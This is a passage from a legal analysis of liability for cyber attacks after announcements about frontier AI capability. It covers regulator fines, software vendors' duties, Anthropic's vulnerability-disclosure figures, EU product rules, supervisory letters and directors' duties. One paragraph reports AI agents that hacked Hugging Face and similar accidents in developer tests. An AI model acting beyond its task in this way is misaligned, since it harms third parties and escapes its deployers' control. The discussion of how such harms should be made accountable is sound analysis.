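For a larger company, the sums under the Californian statute are far higher than British fines. South Staffordshire's fine was about £1.52 for each person whose data appeared online, and none of it goes to them. If all of them had qualified under the Californian statute, the minimum damages would have been about $68 million, so the meaning of "reasonable security" matters more there than in any of the British cases. In 2016 California's attorney general described the CIS controls as a minimum, and said that failing to adopt all those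 relevant to an organisation showed a lack of reasonable security. Monthly updates meet that minimum. However, meeting it gives a company no defence if a jury thinks the updates were too slow, whereas Ohio's statute does provide a defence.

Australia's Privacy Act requires organisations to take steps that are "reasonable in the circumstances" to protect personal information, which is close to the wording of negligence. In October 2025 the Federal Court imposed the first civil penalty under the Act, on the pathology company Australian Clinical Labs. The company had bought a smaller business, Medlab, in December 2021, and about ten weeks later attackers took data on more than 223,000 people from Medlab's systems. Australian Clinical Labs admitted that it had failed to identify weaknesses in those systems, relied too heavily on an outside contractor, and been slow to assess and report the attack.

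The penalty was A$5.8 million, of which A$4.2 million was for poor security and the rest for slow assessment and reporting. The two sides had agreed the facts and the total, so the judgment does not settle how a court would treat a disputed warning, but it shows that a buyer quickly becomes responsible for existing weaknesses. A company that bought a poorly protected business in the summer of 2026, when governments and security firms were warning about AI, would struggle to argue that ten weeks was too short to act.

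### How long a decision takes

Enforcement takes so long that none of these cases could have depended on what a frontier model can do. The Commissioner decided Capita's case 30 months after the attack, Advanced's after 32 months and South Staffordshire's 45 months after the company reported the theft. The Australian judgment came more than three and a half years after the attack on Medlab. The companies' failings before the attacks had all occurred by March 2023, so nobody could fairly judge them against a warning from April 2026.

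At the same pace, the Commissioner would decide a case about an attack in the weeks after the Mythos announcement no earlier than late 2028, and Calder's case between spring 2029 and summer 2030. The first public sign could come sooner, because he sometimes announces a proposed fine, as he did for Advanced two years after it was attacked.

Most of the delay comes from the enforcement process. Investigators need the forensic report, the company's policies and several rounds of answers, and the company then has a right to comment on the proposed fine. South Staffordshire admitted the infringements in November 2023 but waited two and a half years for the decision. A settlement saves the time an appeal would take, but it means no tribunal will rule on the regulator's reasoning.

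Some infringements will begin before the announcements and continue after them. The Commissioner found that Capita's poor control of administrators' accounts had lasted from the day the GDPR took effect until the attack, almost five years. If he found that Calder's monthly update cycle had been inadequate since 2024, he could establish the infringement without any AI warning. He could still use the ministers' letter, the Five Eyes statement and his own blog post to argue that keeping the monthly cycle after the spring of 2026 was more careless than before, and raise the fine for that reason.

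## Software and service vendors

Calder did not write the remote-access software that the intruder used, and could not have found or fixed its flaw. Suppose the maker is Fellgate, a firm of thirty people that sells the program to several thousand small businesses. Fellgate can inspect the code, test it and publish a fix, and a researcher who finds a flaw will normally tell Fellgate before telling the public. After a capability announcement, a court can therefore expect more of Fellgate than of Calder. But Fellgate's lawyers wrote Calder's contract for the program, and it almost certainly limits what Fellgate has to pay in damages. Whether anyone recovers money from Fellgate depends as much on that limit as on how careful Fellgate was.

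### General notice and actual notice

By the end of April 2026, every software maker had general notice, meaning it knew or should have known that a model could find flaws in almost any program. Fellgate has actual notice only when somebody tells it about a particular flaw in its own product. A careful maker responds to general notice by searching its code for flaws, which it could do by November with commercially available models. It responds to actual notice by fixing the flaw within a reasonable time and warning its customers if the fix will take long.

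On 22 May 2026 Anthropic published an update on Project Glasswing, its programme for getting important software fixed. Its staff had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain, and had found an estimated 6,202 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had reported only about 530 of these to developers, who had fixed 75, or 14%. The developers had no actual notice of the unreported flaws. Simon and colleagues compare the 6,202 flaws with 97 confirmed fixes, which suggests a fix rate below 2%, but the two numbers count different things. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the original tally, in which the 97 were fixes to 1,596 reported flaws of every severity.

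The latest count comes from the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) keeps of its reports.

| Flaws of all severities in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |

In May Anthropic said there were few fixes partly because it normally gave developers 90 days before publishing a flaw. That explanation is weaker now, because the 90 days for everything it had reported by 22 May had run out by 20 August. Even if all 629 fixes in the November count were for those early reports, 967 of the 1,596 flaws would still have no known fix. Some developers may have fixed flaws quietly, and some of the reports were probably wrong or trivial. The rest of Anthropic's explanation still holds. Its reports were adding to the work of people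 who were already overloaded, and several had asked it to slow down.

*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. A court hearing a claim about one flaw could avoid this dispute because it would need only the report on that flaw and the date the developer received it.

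Anthropic's reports also differ in how much notice they give. For 1,862 of the 5,087, an outside security firm had reproduced the flaw and assessed its severity before the report went out. A developer who receives such a report can hardly deny knowing of the flaw. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, without that check, and warns that some may be false alarms. These are closer to the vague warning in *Jeromson*, which obliged the employer to make inquiries even though it did not prove a danger. Developers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports and would find it hard to deny receiving those.

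### How long a vendor has to fix a flaw

Suppose that a researcher told Fellgate about the remote-access flaw on 1 August, and that Fellgate published its fix on 26 October, 19 days before the intruder got into Calder. Fellgate's 86 days would fall just within the 90-day convention that most researchers followed in 2026. But Anthropic reported in May that developers took two weeks on average to fix serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found, and a claimant would argue that a commercial vendor should be at least as fast as volunteers.

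Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the deadline for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027. Developers have 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others, and can have another 14 days if they are making progress. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is 7 days. Anthropic includes a proposed fix where it can. A private company's deadline does not bind a court, but it is useful evidence of what the industry thinks possible, like the Information Commissioner's comparison of Capita with 16 similar services. A vendor that misses the deadline may also find the flaw published while its customers have no fix.

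Fellgate's best answer would be the number of reports it received. Epoch AI found that the number of high and critical flaws published each month rose to more than 3.5 times its previous record after the Mythos announcement. Some security teams complain of "vulnerability slop", AI-found flaws that they feel obliged to fix although almost nobody could use them to do harm. A small firm can reasonably fix the worst flaws first. But a flaw that lets strangers in through remote-access software should come first on any list, so the number of reports would help Fellgate only if it had been working on something worse.

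Fellgate's delay may have harmed Calder's customers even though the fix came out before the attack. If Fellgate had published the fix in mid-August, Calder would have installed it in its next monthly round, before the November attack. Calder's 19-day delay and Fellgate's 86-day delay would then both be causes of the theft, and neither company could avoid liability by blaming the other.

Fellgate still has work to do after it publishes a fix, since attackers can turn the fix into an exploit. In May, Anthropic advised developers to make updates easy to install and to be more persistent with users who had not installed them. For Fellgate that might mean switching on automatic updates, or phoning the few hundred customers still running the old version.

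### Contract terms and their limits

Calder pays Fellgate £3,000 a year on Fellgate's standard terms. Like most software contracts, these terms promise little about security, exclude liability for lost profits and other indirect losses, and cap liability for everything else at one year's fees. If the attack cost Calder £300,000, it could recover at most 1% of that under the contract.

American courts usually enforce such terms between businesses, sometimes even when the vendor knew of the fault. In *M. A. Mortenson Co v Timberline Software* (2000), a building contractor prepared a bid with Timberline's program, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew of the bug and had sent a corrected version to some other customers. The Washington Supreme Court still enforced the licence, which limited the contractor's remedy to the price of the software. If actual notice of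 the specific bug did not defeat the limit, a general announcement about what AI can find would not either.

English judges have more power over these clauses. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury that its negligence causes, and any limit in its standard terms on liability for other losses must be reasonable. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a council set its local tax too low because ICL's software had overstated the number of taxpayers. The contract capped ICL's liability at £100,000, although ICL was insured for £50 million, and the courts refused to apply the cap. But in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a cap equal to the price of the software because two experienced businesses of similar strength had agreed to it.

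The 1977 Act requires the judge to assess a clause by what the parties knew, or ought to have known, when they made the contract. A capability announcement can therefore affect a limitation clause only if the contract was made or renewed after the announcement. If Calder renewed in July 2026, it could argue that both companies should have known that attacks on remote-access software had become easier, and that only Fellgate could fix the code. Fellgate could reply that a firm of thirty people can sell a program for £3,000 only if it is not insuring every customer against the same risk. Calder probably has the better argument because it had no real chance to negotiate, but Fellgate would get more sympathy than ICL did.

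Insurers also have a reason to test these contracts, because an insurer with hundreds of similar claims might find them worth the legal costs when a single small customer rarely would. After a ransomware attack on Blackbaud, a company that sells software to charities and schools, insurers that had covered its customers' losses sued it for breach of contract. On 13 February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court revived two of their suits and let them seek their policyholders' losses together (Gross, 2026, *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle For Cyber Incident Recovery*).

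Calder's own customers never agreed to Fellgate's terms, so the cap does not bind them. But in England the defrauded customer would have to sue Fellgate in negligence for a purely financial loss, which is even harder than suing Calder. The man in hospital has a better claim. In *Haseldine v Daw* (1941), engineers carelessly repaired a lift, it fell, and the Court of Appeal held them liable to an injured visitor with whom they had no contract. The man in hospital would be asking an English court to go beyond *Haseldine*, because software is less directly connected to the injury than a lift is, and a criminal's act came between Fellgate's work and the harm.

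### Delta v CrowdStrike

The most important current case on a software vendor's liability concerns the CrowdStrike update that crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, disrupting some 1.3 million customers, and reset 40,000 servers by hand. It estimates its loss at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers say a 2022 contract limits any liability to "single-digit millions", so the dispute over the contract matters far more than the size of the loss.

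Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024. As NBC Philadelphia reported, CrowdStrike replied that Delta was trying to turn a contract claim into a tort claim, which Georgia's economic loss rule forbids. Under that rule, a company whose only loss is financial has to rely on its contract, unless the defendant broke a legal duty that exists independently of the contract. Without such a rule, a customer could avoid almost any agreed limit on liability by describing a breach of contract as negligence.

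A claim of gross negligence may get around the limit. Georgia's statute defines gross negligence as failing to take even the care that a careless person would take, and Georgia courts generally do not let a contract protect a company from it. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe held that this was enough for the claim to proceed, and noted that CrowdStrike's president had said the company did something "horribly wrong" (KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*). She also let Delta argue that CrowdStrike had trespassed on its computers, because Delta had opted out of automatic updates.

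The ruling helps Delta less than that suggests. Under Georgia's lenient test, a judge can dismiss a claim at this stage only if it is certain to fail. According to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* (2025), the judge was not persuaded by Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule, and noted that two sophisticated companies could have contracted out of the rule. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* (2025) reported that she dismissed the fraud claim, but KSL reported that a narrower version survived. According to CrowdStrike's (2026) investor report for the three months to 30 April, the case was still in discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence. No court has yet decided whether the contract limits Delta's damages.

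*Delta* suggests that actual notice helps a customer escape a liability cap much more than general notice does. A vendor that never scanned its code with a frontier model may have been careless, but few judges would call that a failure to take even slight care while most of its competitors weren't scanning either. A vendor that left a verified report of a critical flaw unopened for three months would be much more likely to be found grossly negligent. *Mortenson* still favours the vendor on the contract itself, so the customer would need a state where gross negligence overrides the cap.

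The case also gives vendors a reason not to cut their tests short to get fixes out faster. Fellgate could send each fix to a few dozen customers first and to the rest a day later. That precaution takes little time, and Delta accuses CrowdStrike of omitting it.

Passengers whose flights Delta and other airlines had cancelled also sued CrowdStrike for negligence and public nuisance in federal court in Texas. Like Calder's customers, they had no contract with the company that wrote the software. The judge dismissed their case because a federal law on airline deregulation overrides such claims (Bloomberg Tax, *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*, 2025). The Fifth Circuit (2026) affirmed the dismissal in May without giving reasons. Neither court decided whether a vendor owes a duty to its customers' customers.

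### The Cyber Resilience Act

European Union law is moving from contracts towards fixed obligations. The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which include most software and connected devices sold in the EU, wherever the maker is based. Its reporting rules began to apply on 11 September 2026, and most of the rest will apply from 11 December 2027.

Since September, a maker has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in its product. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available. It must also inform affected users. These rules cover products already on the market, so Fellgate would not have been exempt in November merely because its program was old.

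The 24-hour period starts only when the maker has reliable evidence that somebody has used the flaw against a system without its owner's permission. A call from Calder's IT contractor about the break-in would very probably start it, but a report from Anthropic that its model had written a working exploit in a laboratory would not.

From December 2027, makers must not sell products with known exploitable flaws and must fix newly discovered ones without delay, as Simon and colleagues summarise. They must also list the components in each product, check the open-source parts they use, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. Because the Act also requires effective and regular security tests, makers cannot rely on not having looked for flaws. A test that misses flaws a cheap public model can find will be hard to defend as effective.

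Regulators will be able to fine a maker up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act itself does not give Calder's customers compensation. Britain has no equivalent for ordinary business software, since its 2022 product security law covers only connected consumer devices. But Fellgate would probably send the same warning to all its customers, so Calder might well learn of an attack because of a European rule. The warning would give Calder itself actual notice.

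### When software is a defective product

Compensation comes from a separate law, the Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that come onto the EU market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even without proof of carelessness. It expressly covers software, whether installed or used over the internet. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such code into something it sells is liable for the whole product.

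A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers, among other things, how people will foreseeably use the product, its cybersecurity requirements, and when it left the manufacturer's control. A toaster leaves the manufacturer's control when the shop receives it, but software stays under its maker's control for as long as the maker supplies updates. A maker can therefore be liable for a flaw that it should have fixed with an update years after the sale.

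Under the directive, software is not defective merely because a better version came out later, and the claimant must normally prove the defect and its link to the harm. If the maker broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that harm, the court presumes the defect. The Cyber Resilience Act will supply many such rules. The maker cannot reduce its liability because a hacker's crime contributed to the harm, but it does have a defence if the owner failed to install an update that would have prevented it. On the original facts, that defence would help Fellgate more than Calder, whose customers would blame the 19 days on Calder.

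The manufacturer has a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. EU judges use an objective test that includes the most advanced knowledge, provided it was accessible. In the 1997 Court of Justice case on the old directive, the Advocate General, who advises the court, gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European manufacturer could not be expected to know.

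In April 2026, a maker could have argued that Mythos Preview was like the Manchurian journal, because only some fifty organisations could use it. That argument matters little under the new directive, which applies from December 2026, when strong flaw-finding models were already on general sale. The defence also depends on what could be discovered throughout the period in which the maker controls the product. A vendor that can still send out updates in 2028 would have to show that nobody could have discovered the flaw with the models of 2028.

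Some lawyers would say the defence never suited software flaws. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), people caught hepatitis C from transfusions at a time when no test could identify the infected bags. An English judge, applying the law that implemented the old directive, rejected the defence because suppliers already knew that some blood carried the virus. Software makers similarly know that large programs contain flaws, even when they cannot say where. But a maker could argue that each coding mistake is a separate defect, which it could not discover until a method of finding it existed. Member states may also abolish the defence for their own courts, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive.

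Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of personal files. It does not compensate purely financial loss or a breach of privacy alone. Delta would get nothing from it. If Calder were in Lyon, the customer who paid the fake bill would get nothing either, because the intruder copied her details without destroying anything. The man in hospital would have a claim against Fellgate, and no clause in Fellgate's contract could limit it. The mass data-theft claims that vendors might fear would therefore have to be brought under data-protection law, which already lets the regulator fine a service provider directly, as it did Advanced.

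The directive does not apply in Britain, which still uses its Consumer Protection Act 1987. It remains uncertain whether downloaded software counts as a product under that Act, which the Law Commission began reviewing in 2025.

### What customers should ask, and when trust is careless

Calder could not have checked Fellgate's code, and a court would not expect it to. The owner of the building in *Haseldine* escaped liability because he had hired competent engineers to maintain a machine he did not understand. By contrast, in *Woodward v Mayor of Hastings* (1945), a boy slipped on an icy school step, and the school's governors could not blame the cleaner, because clearing a step needs no technical knowledge. A company can leave technical work to a competent supplier but has to check what anyone could see.

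After the announcements, a customer can reasonably be expected to ask more of its vendors. The law firm Covington (2026) suggested that companies consider whether their contracts require vendors to disclose flaws and fix them within deadlines that depend on the risk. It also recommended lists of the components in important software, so that a company can quickly tell whether a newly published flaw affects it, and a procedure for passing vendors' warnings to someone who will act on them. Simon and colleagues expect business customers to start demanding contractual promises about AI-enabled security tools.

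A bank can negotiate terms like these, and its supervisors have their own rules on outsourcing. Calder cannot negotiate this way with Fellgate, let alone Microsoft, but it can choose between products. It can also ask Fellgate how long it usually takes to fix a serious flaw, whether it will email Calder when attackers are using one, whether updates are automatic, and when support for this version will end. Fellgate could answer all of these questions in one email. If Fellgate refused to answer and Calder renewed anyway, the customers would have good evidence against Calder. If Calder never asked, the customers would still have to show that a reply would have led it to act differently.

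Relying on the vendor becomes careless once the customer knows, or could easily see, that the vendor is not doing the job. Calder can read the version number on its own screen, so Fellgate's reputation would not excuse Calder for running an old version. A customer also cannot rely on a vendor that has announced the end of support, as Microsoft had for the Windows version that South Staffordshire was still using.

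Suppose Calder paid an IT contractor to visit on the third Monday of each month and install updates, and the contractor did so. Calder could not say that it had delegated prompt updating, because it had bought only monthly visits. But it might still have a claim against the contractor, since a competent one who read the warnings of April and June should have told Calder that monthly visits were no longer enough. Under the GDPR, Calder must also choose suppliers that give "sufficient guarantees" about security if they handle its customers' data, so choosing a cheap contractor that does not give them can itself be an infringement.

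### The AI developer as a vendor

AI developers also sell software, and they have been unusually open about how criminals could use it. In its update of 22 May, Anthropic conceded that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of models like Mythos. Eighteen days later, it put Claude Fable 5 on general sale. A claimant would cite the two dates as evidence that Anthropic could foresee misuse when it released the model. Anthropic would reply that by June it had built the safeguards it lacked in May, and that Fable 5 passed risky hacking requests to a weaker model.

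The concession is close to the best evidence of foresight a claimant could have, but foresight was never likely to be the hard part of the claim. In England, the claimant would need to bring the developer within one of Lord Goff's exceptions, probably the one for somebody who creates a danger that others may exploit. A developer that published the weights of a model that obeyed every hacking request would somewhat resemble the villager who left fireworks in an unlocked shed. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of the danger, so its announcement is evidence of care as well as foresight. The claimant would also have to prove which model the intruder used, which Calder's customers may never find out.

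Anthropic also knows about flaws in other companies' products before those companies do. By November, outside firms had confirmed that 6,009 of its findings were real, but Anthropic had told developers about only 1,862 of the findings those firms had checked, partly because it lacked the capacity to report them all. If a criminal independently found and used an unreported flaw, Anthropic would probably owe the victims nothing, because the law rarely requires people to warn strangers of dangers they did not create. Its legal position would be much worse if the criminal had learned of the flaw by stealing its list.

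Critics are now more concerned with what AI systems do without a criminal's help. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks evidence that hackers have used the new models to damaging effect is "incredibly thin". In *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security* (2026), he instead discusses OpenAI's agents, which hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and similar accidents in Anthropic's tests. He criticises the developers for writing letters telling governments and the security industry to deal with the consequences. He wants their next letter to set out a realistic framework of legal accountability for what AI agents do in cyberspace.

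In such a case the developer could not blame an outside criminal, so the rule against liability for other people's crimes would not protect it. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) proposes that the law treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, so that a company answers for them as it would for its staff. Schneier was writing about false statements, such as those in Google's AI search summaries, for which a German court had just held Google liable. If the proposal were applied to hacking, nobody would need to prove that a developer foresaw what its own agents did, because employers are liable for their employees' wrongs at work without such proof. The proposal would not make the developer liable when a criminal downloads an open-weight model, because the criminal is the one who deploys it.

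## Boards and their regulators

The Information Commissioner is the only regulator likely to question Calder about its security, and he would do so after the theft. Banks, insurers and internet infrastructure companies also have supervisors who can question them before anything goes wrong. Between April and July 2026, four sets of supervisors wrote to these firms about frontier models.

| Regulator and date | Recipients | Deadline | New expectations? |
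|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, 21 April | Operators of essential services | None, but Ofcom promised to follow up | Not mentioned; relies on existing duties |
| Financial Conduct Authority, Bank of England and Treasury, 15 May | Regulated financial firms | None | Expressly none |
| New York Department of Financial Services, 21 May | All licensed firms, and their security chiefs | None | Expressly no new legal requirements |
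| European Central Bank, 7 July | Chief executives of the euro area's largest banks | Action plan by 31 October | No disclaimer; relies on existing EU law |

### What the supervisors asked for

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, oversees the security of companies that run the country's internet exchanges and domain-name systems. In *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), Ofcom's infrastructure director told these companies to assess the risk from frontier models, take measures in line with the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework and follow any NCSC advice on frontier AI. Describing AISI's test of Mythos Preview, Black wrote that the model was "incrementally more capable", whereas six days earlier the ministers had called it substantially more capable than its predecessors. A company could quote her to argue that the April warnings were mixed.

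In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury went further in describing the danger, telling firms that current models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. They wanted boards and senior managers to understand the risk well enough to set strategy and oversee the people managing it. They also said firms should fix flaws more quickly and more often, account for outdated systems in spending decisions, and consider AI-enabled defences and insurance. But in a footnote to the sentence telling firms to be "taking active steps", the authorities say the statement is "not intended to introduce new expectations". The law firm Baker McKenzie found it unclear whether the advice on automated defences applied to every firm or only to those using frontier AI themselves, and suggested that firms record why they did or did not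 adopt such defences.

The New York Department of Financial Services, which licenses banks, insurers and money transmitters in the state, published two letters on the same day. In one, it listed 20 measures for firms to consider in a "heightened threat environment", which it defined as a time when cyber risks are "significantly elevated" and therefore very likely to affect a firm's systems, private data or operations. It said such an environment could be caused by, for example, geopolitical events or technological developments such as the release of frontier AI models. In the other letter, an advisory, it urged chief information security officers to fix flaws faster, test AI-written code before using it, map their dependence on suppliers, and check whether their alarms could keep up with faster attacks.

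The New York scheme comes closest to giving a capability announcement legal effect, because a model release can move a firm from a lower level of vigilance to a higher one. The department did not explain how a firm returns to the lower level. *NYDFS issues guidance in a heightened cybersecurity environment* (2026), a post on the legal blog Data Protection Report, predicted that each new release would raise the threat again until the heightened level became normal. This has probably happened already, given how many strong models came out between June and November. The department also wrote that the dangerous models were "not yet broadly available", although GPT-5.5, which AISI considered comparable to Mythos, had been on general sale since April.

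American regulators had otherwise set no formal expectations by the end of May, according to *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026).

The European Central Bank (ECB) was the only one of the four to demand a document by a set date. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), the chair of its supervisory board asked each large bank for an action plan with concrete measures, resources, clear responsibilities and a timetable. She wanted banks to start with faster fixes, better monitoring and supplier checks, and to protect internet-facing systems first. The demand also covered the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, according to *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026).

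Two smaller points in Buch's letter may matter in court. She postponed the banks' annual IT questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider relaxing other work case by case, so that security staff could concentrate on the threat. A bank that delayed a less urgent task in the autumn of 2026 can point to that offer. She also wrote that the move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers "must start now". A large euro-area bank therefore cannot treat Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement of 5 December as its first warning about encryption.

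The plans have not yet led to any public result. According to the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), a paper for euro-area finance ministers, the ECB was assessing them on 9 November and intended to share examples of good practice with banks. EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026) reported that the ECB was still assessing them in December.

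The plans must correct widespread weaknesses. The ECB's separate annual review of banks found deficiencies in cyber security and information technology at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters poor scores, according to Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*. Yet the ECB imposed new measures on 78 banks in 2026, and the number of measures fell by about half from the year before, according to trend.at's *EZB* (2026). Only 12% of the measures concerned operational risk, which normally includes cyber attacks. The ECB said it was prioritising serious weaknesses and threatened enforcement against banks that do not fix them.

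### How advice acquires legal force

A list of best practices is not binding, but the rules it is based on are, and some of those rules require firms to do more when the threat grows.

New York's cybersecurity regulation (Part 500) requires a licensed firm to update its risk assessment every year, and whenever a change in its business or in technology materially changes its cyber risk. In its guidance, the New York Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) cited the release of frontier models as an example of technology that can "materially change cybersecurity risks". This created no new requirement, because the department was only telling firms that they might now meet the condition for an existing one. An insurer that did not update its risk assessment in the summer of 2026 would have to explain why the department's example did not apply to it.

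The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025, works in a similar way. Article 13 requires all but the smallest firms to monitor technological developments continuously and keep up with the latest ways of managing risk, to counter new kinds of attack. This resembles the duty in *Stokes* to keep reasonably abreast of developing knowledge, but a regulator can enforce Article 13 before anyone has suffered harm. Buch based her requests on DORA. The ECB would probably have needed a formal decision before it could fine a bank for sending no action plan. But a bank that had given no thought to faster attacks might already be in breach of Article 13, even without her letter.

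Since March 2025, banks and other important financial firms in Britain have had to show that they can keep essential services running, within limits they set themselves, through "severe but plausible" disruption. Now that three authorities have announced that a model can outdo a skilled hacker, a bank can hardly exclude an attack of that quality from its tests as implausible. Baker McKenzie expects supervisors to judge firms' existing controls against this more demanding threat, even though the rules have not changed.

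Ofcom's letter was the shortest of the four but may have the firmest legal footing. Regulation 10 of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 requires operators of essential services to "have regard to" relevant guidance from their regulator. If a letter from Ofcom's infrastructure director counts as guidance, a recipient broke the law if it filed the letter unread, but not if it considered the letter and chose different measures for good reasons.

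Supervisors also enforce their advice by asking firms about it in examinations. *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes a well-established pattern in which NYDFS publishes non-binding guidance and later uses it as the benchmark in examinations and enforcement. A note by another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026), predicts what examiners will ask, including whether a regulated firm's latest risk assessment covers exploits written by AI and whether the regulated firm has shortened its deadlines for fixing flaws.

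The department's record supports the law firms, although they profit from clients' worry. In February 2021 the department warned insurers that criminals were stealing driving-licence numbers through online quotation pages. Starting that April, criminals used agents' stolen passwords to collect the same kind of data from the insurer Travelers through a website that had no second login check. Travelers did not notice for more than seven months. In November 2024 Travelers and another insurer, GEICO, agreed to pay New York a combined $11.3 million. The department penalised them for poor security under Part 500, not for ignoring an alert, but the alert made it very difficult for Travelers to call the attack unforeseeable.

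The clearest British example is Tesco Bank. Visa had warned its members about a particular kind of fraudulent card payment. Tesco Bank blocked such payments on its credit cards but not on its debit cards, and in November 2016 criminals took £2.26 million. The Financial Conduct Authority fined the bank £16.4 million in 2018 and stressed that it had failed to act on a very specific warning. The four communications of 2026 warned firms that attacks would be faster, but none was as specific as Visa's alert, which identified the kind of payment to block.

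In a private claim, supervisors' advice is only evidence. New York courts treat even a breach of a binding state regulation as no more than some evidence of negligence, so a letter that disclaims new requirements cannot count for more. A claimant would use it to prove what the firm knew and what precautions were available. The firm could reply that the department had described its 20 measures as best practices and left the choice to each firm, whereas negligence law demands only reasonable care. That is a good answer for some of the measures, such as issuing hardware tokens to staff, but a poor one for the advice to quickly repair flaws that criminals are already exploiting on internet-facing systems.

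No one would expect a heating company like Calder to read letters addressed to bankers, so these four documents would do little to help its customers' case. The ministers' open letter and the Five Eyes statement would help more, because they were addressed to every business. The four documents could still affect Fellgate, the software firm. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that firms regulated by NYDFS may pass its demands on to their suppliers by contract. If Fellgate sells its remote-access program to one New York insurer, it may have promised that insurer faster fixes, and a court would then ask why its other customers had to wait longer.

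### Who can sue a director

Suppose the attack and the claims that follow make Calder insolvent, and a liquidator takes over to collect money for its creditors. The customers must then compete with the bank and the van-leasing company for whatever is left, so they might prefer to sue the directors, who still have assets of their own.

Customers who sued directors personally would rarely succeed. Under section 170 of the Companies Act 2006, directors owe their duties to the company, not to its customers. A director is liable to a customer only for his own wrong, and being in charge is not enough. In *Williams v Natural Life Health Foods* (1998), the House of Lords held that a managing director was not liable for his company's careless advice because he had not personally assumed responsibility to the people who relied on it. Calder's managing director would have a weaker defence if he had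 telephoned the elderly man himself and promised him an engineer.

The company can sue its directors, usually through a liquidator, a new owner, or a shareholder whom the court allows to sue on its behalf. Section 174 of the Act requires a director to use the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person with the general knowledge that his job calls for, plus any further knowledge he actually has. The knitting companies in *Baker* faced much the same test. The job sets the minimum standard and a director's own expertise can only raise it, so a director who once ran a bank's security team is held to a higher standard than a colleague whose background is in boiler repair.

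Ordinary carelessness is enough to breach section 174. The liquidator could argue that a careful managing director would have heard of the ministers' letter by the summer and called the company's IT contractor. If the managing director personally signed the contract for monthly updates, he cannot say that the decision was somebody else's. Directors of small firms are more exposed in this respect than directors of banks, who are several layers of management away from such decisions.

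In *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999), which followed the collapse of Barings Bank, the judge held that directors may delegate but must stay well enough informed to oversee the people they rely on. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, had been running both the trading and the office that checked it, and he hid enormous losses. Internal auditors had warned about that arrangement months before the collapse, but management left it in place. The judge disqualified three of the bank's senior executives from running companies. A security chief's report to the board about slow updates would be much more like that audit than like anything Anthropic published.

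English judges are nonetheless reluctant to second-guess how a board balances one risk against another. In 2023 the High Court refused permission for ClientEarth, an environmental group that owned 27 shares in Shell, to sue Shell's directors over their climate strategy. The judge thought that directors had to weigh many competing considerations, and that a claimant would have to show their approach was outside the range of reasonable ones. A board that reads a warning about AI, considers the cost of faster updates and decides to install them within a fortnight instead of a day is well within that range. No reported English judgment appears to have ordered a director to compensate the company for a cyber attack.

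Senior managers of British banks also risk being fined personally by their regulators. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not get into their accounts. Carlos Abarca, its chief information officer, had not made sure that a key supplier was ready. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined him £81,620. It did not have to prove that he had caused TSB a particular loss. The statement of 15 May is therefore a more immediate concern than section 174 for the executive in charge of a bank's technology.

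### Delaware's oversight cases

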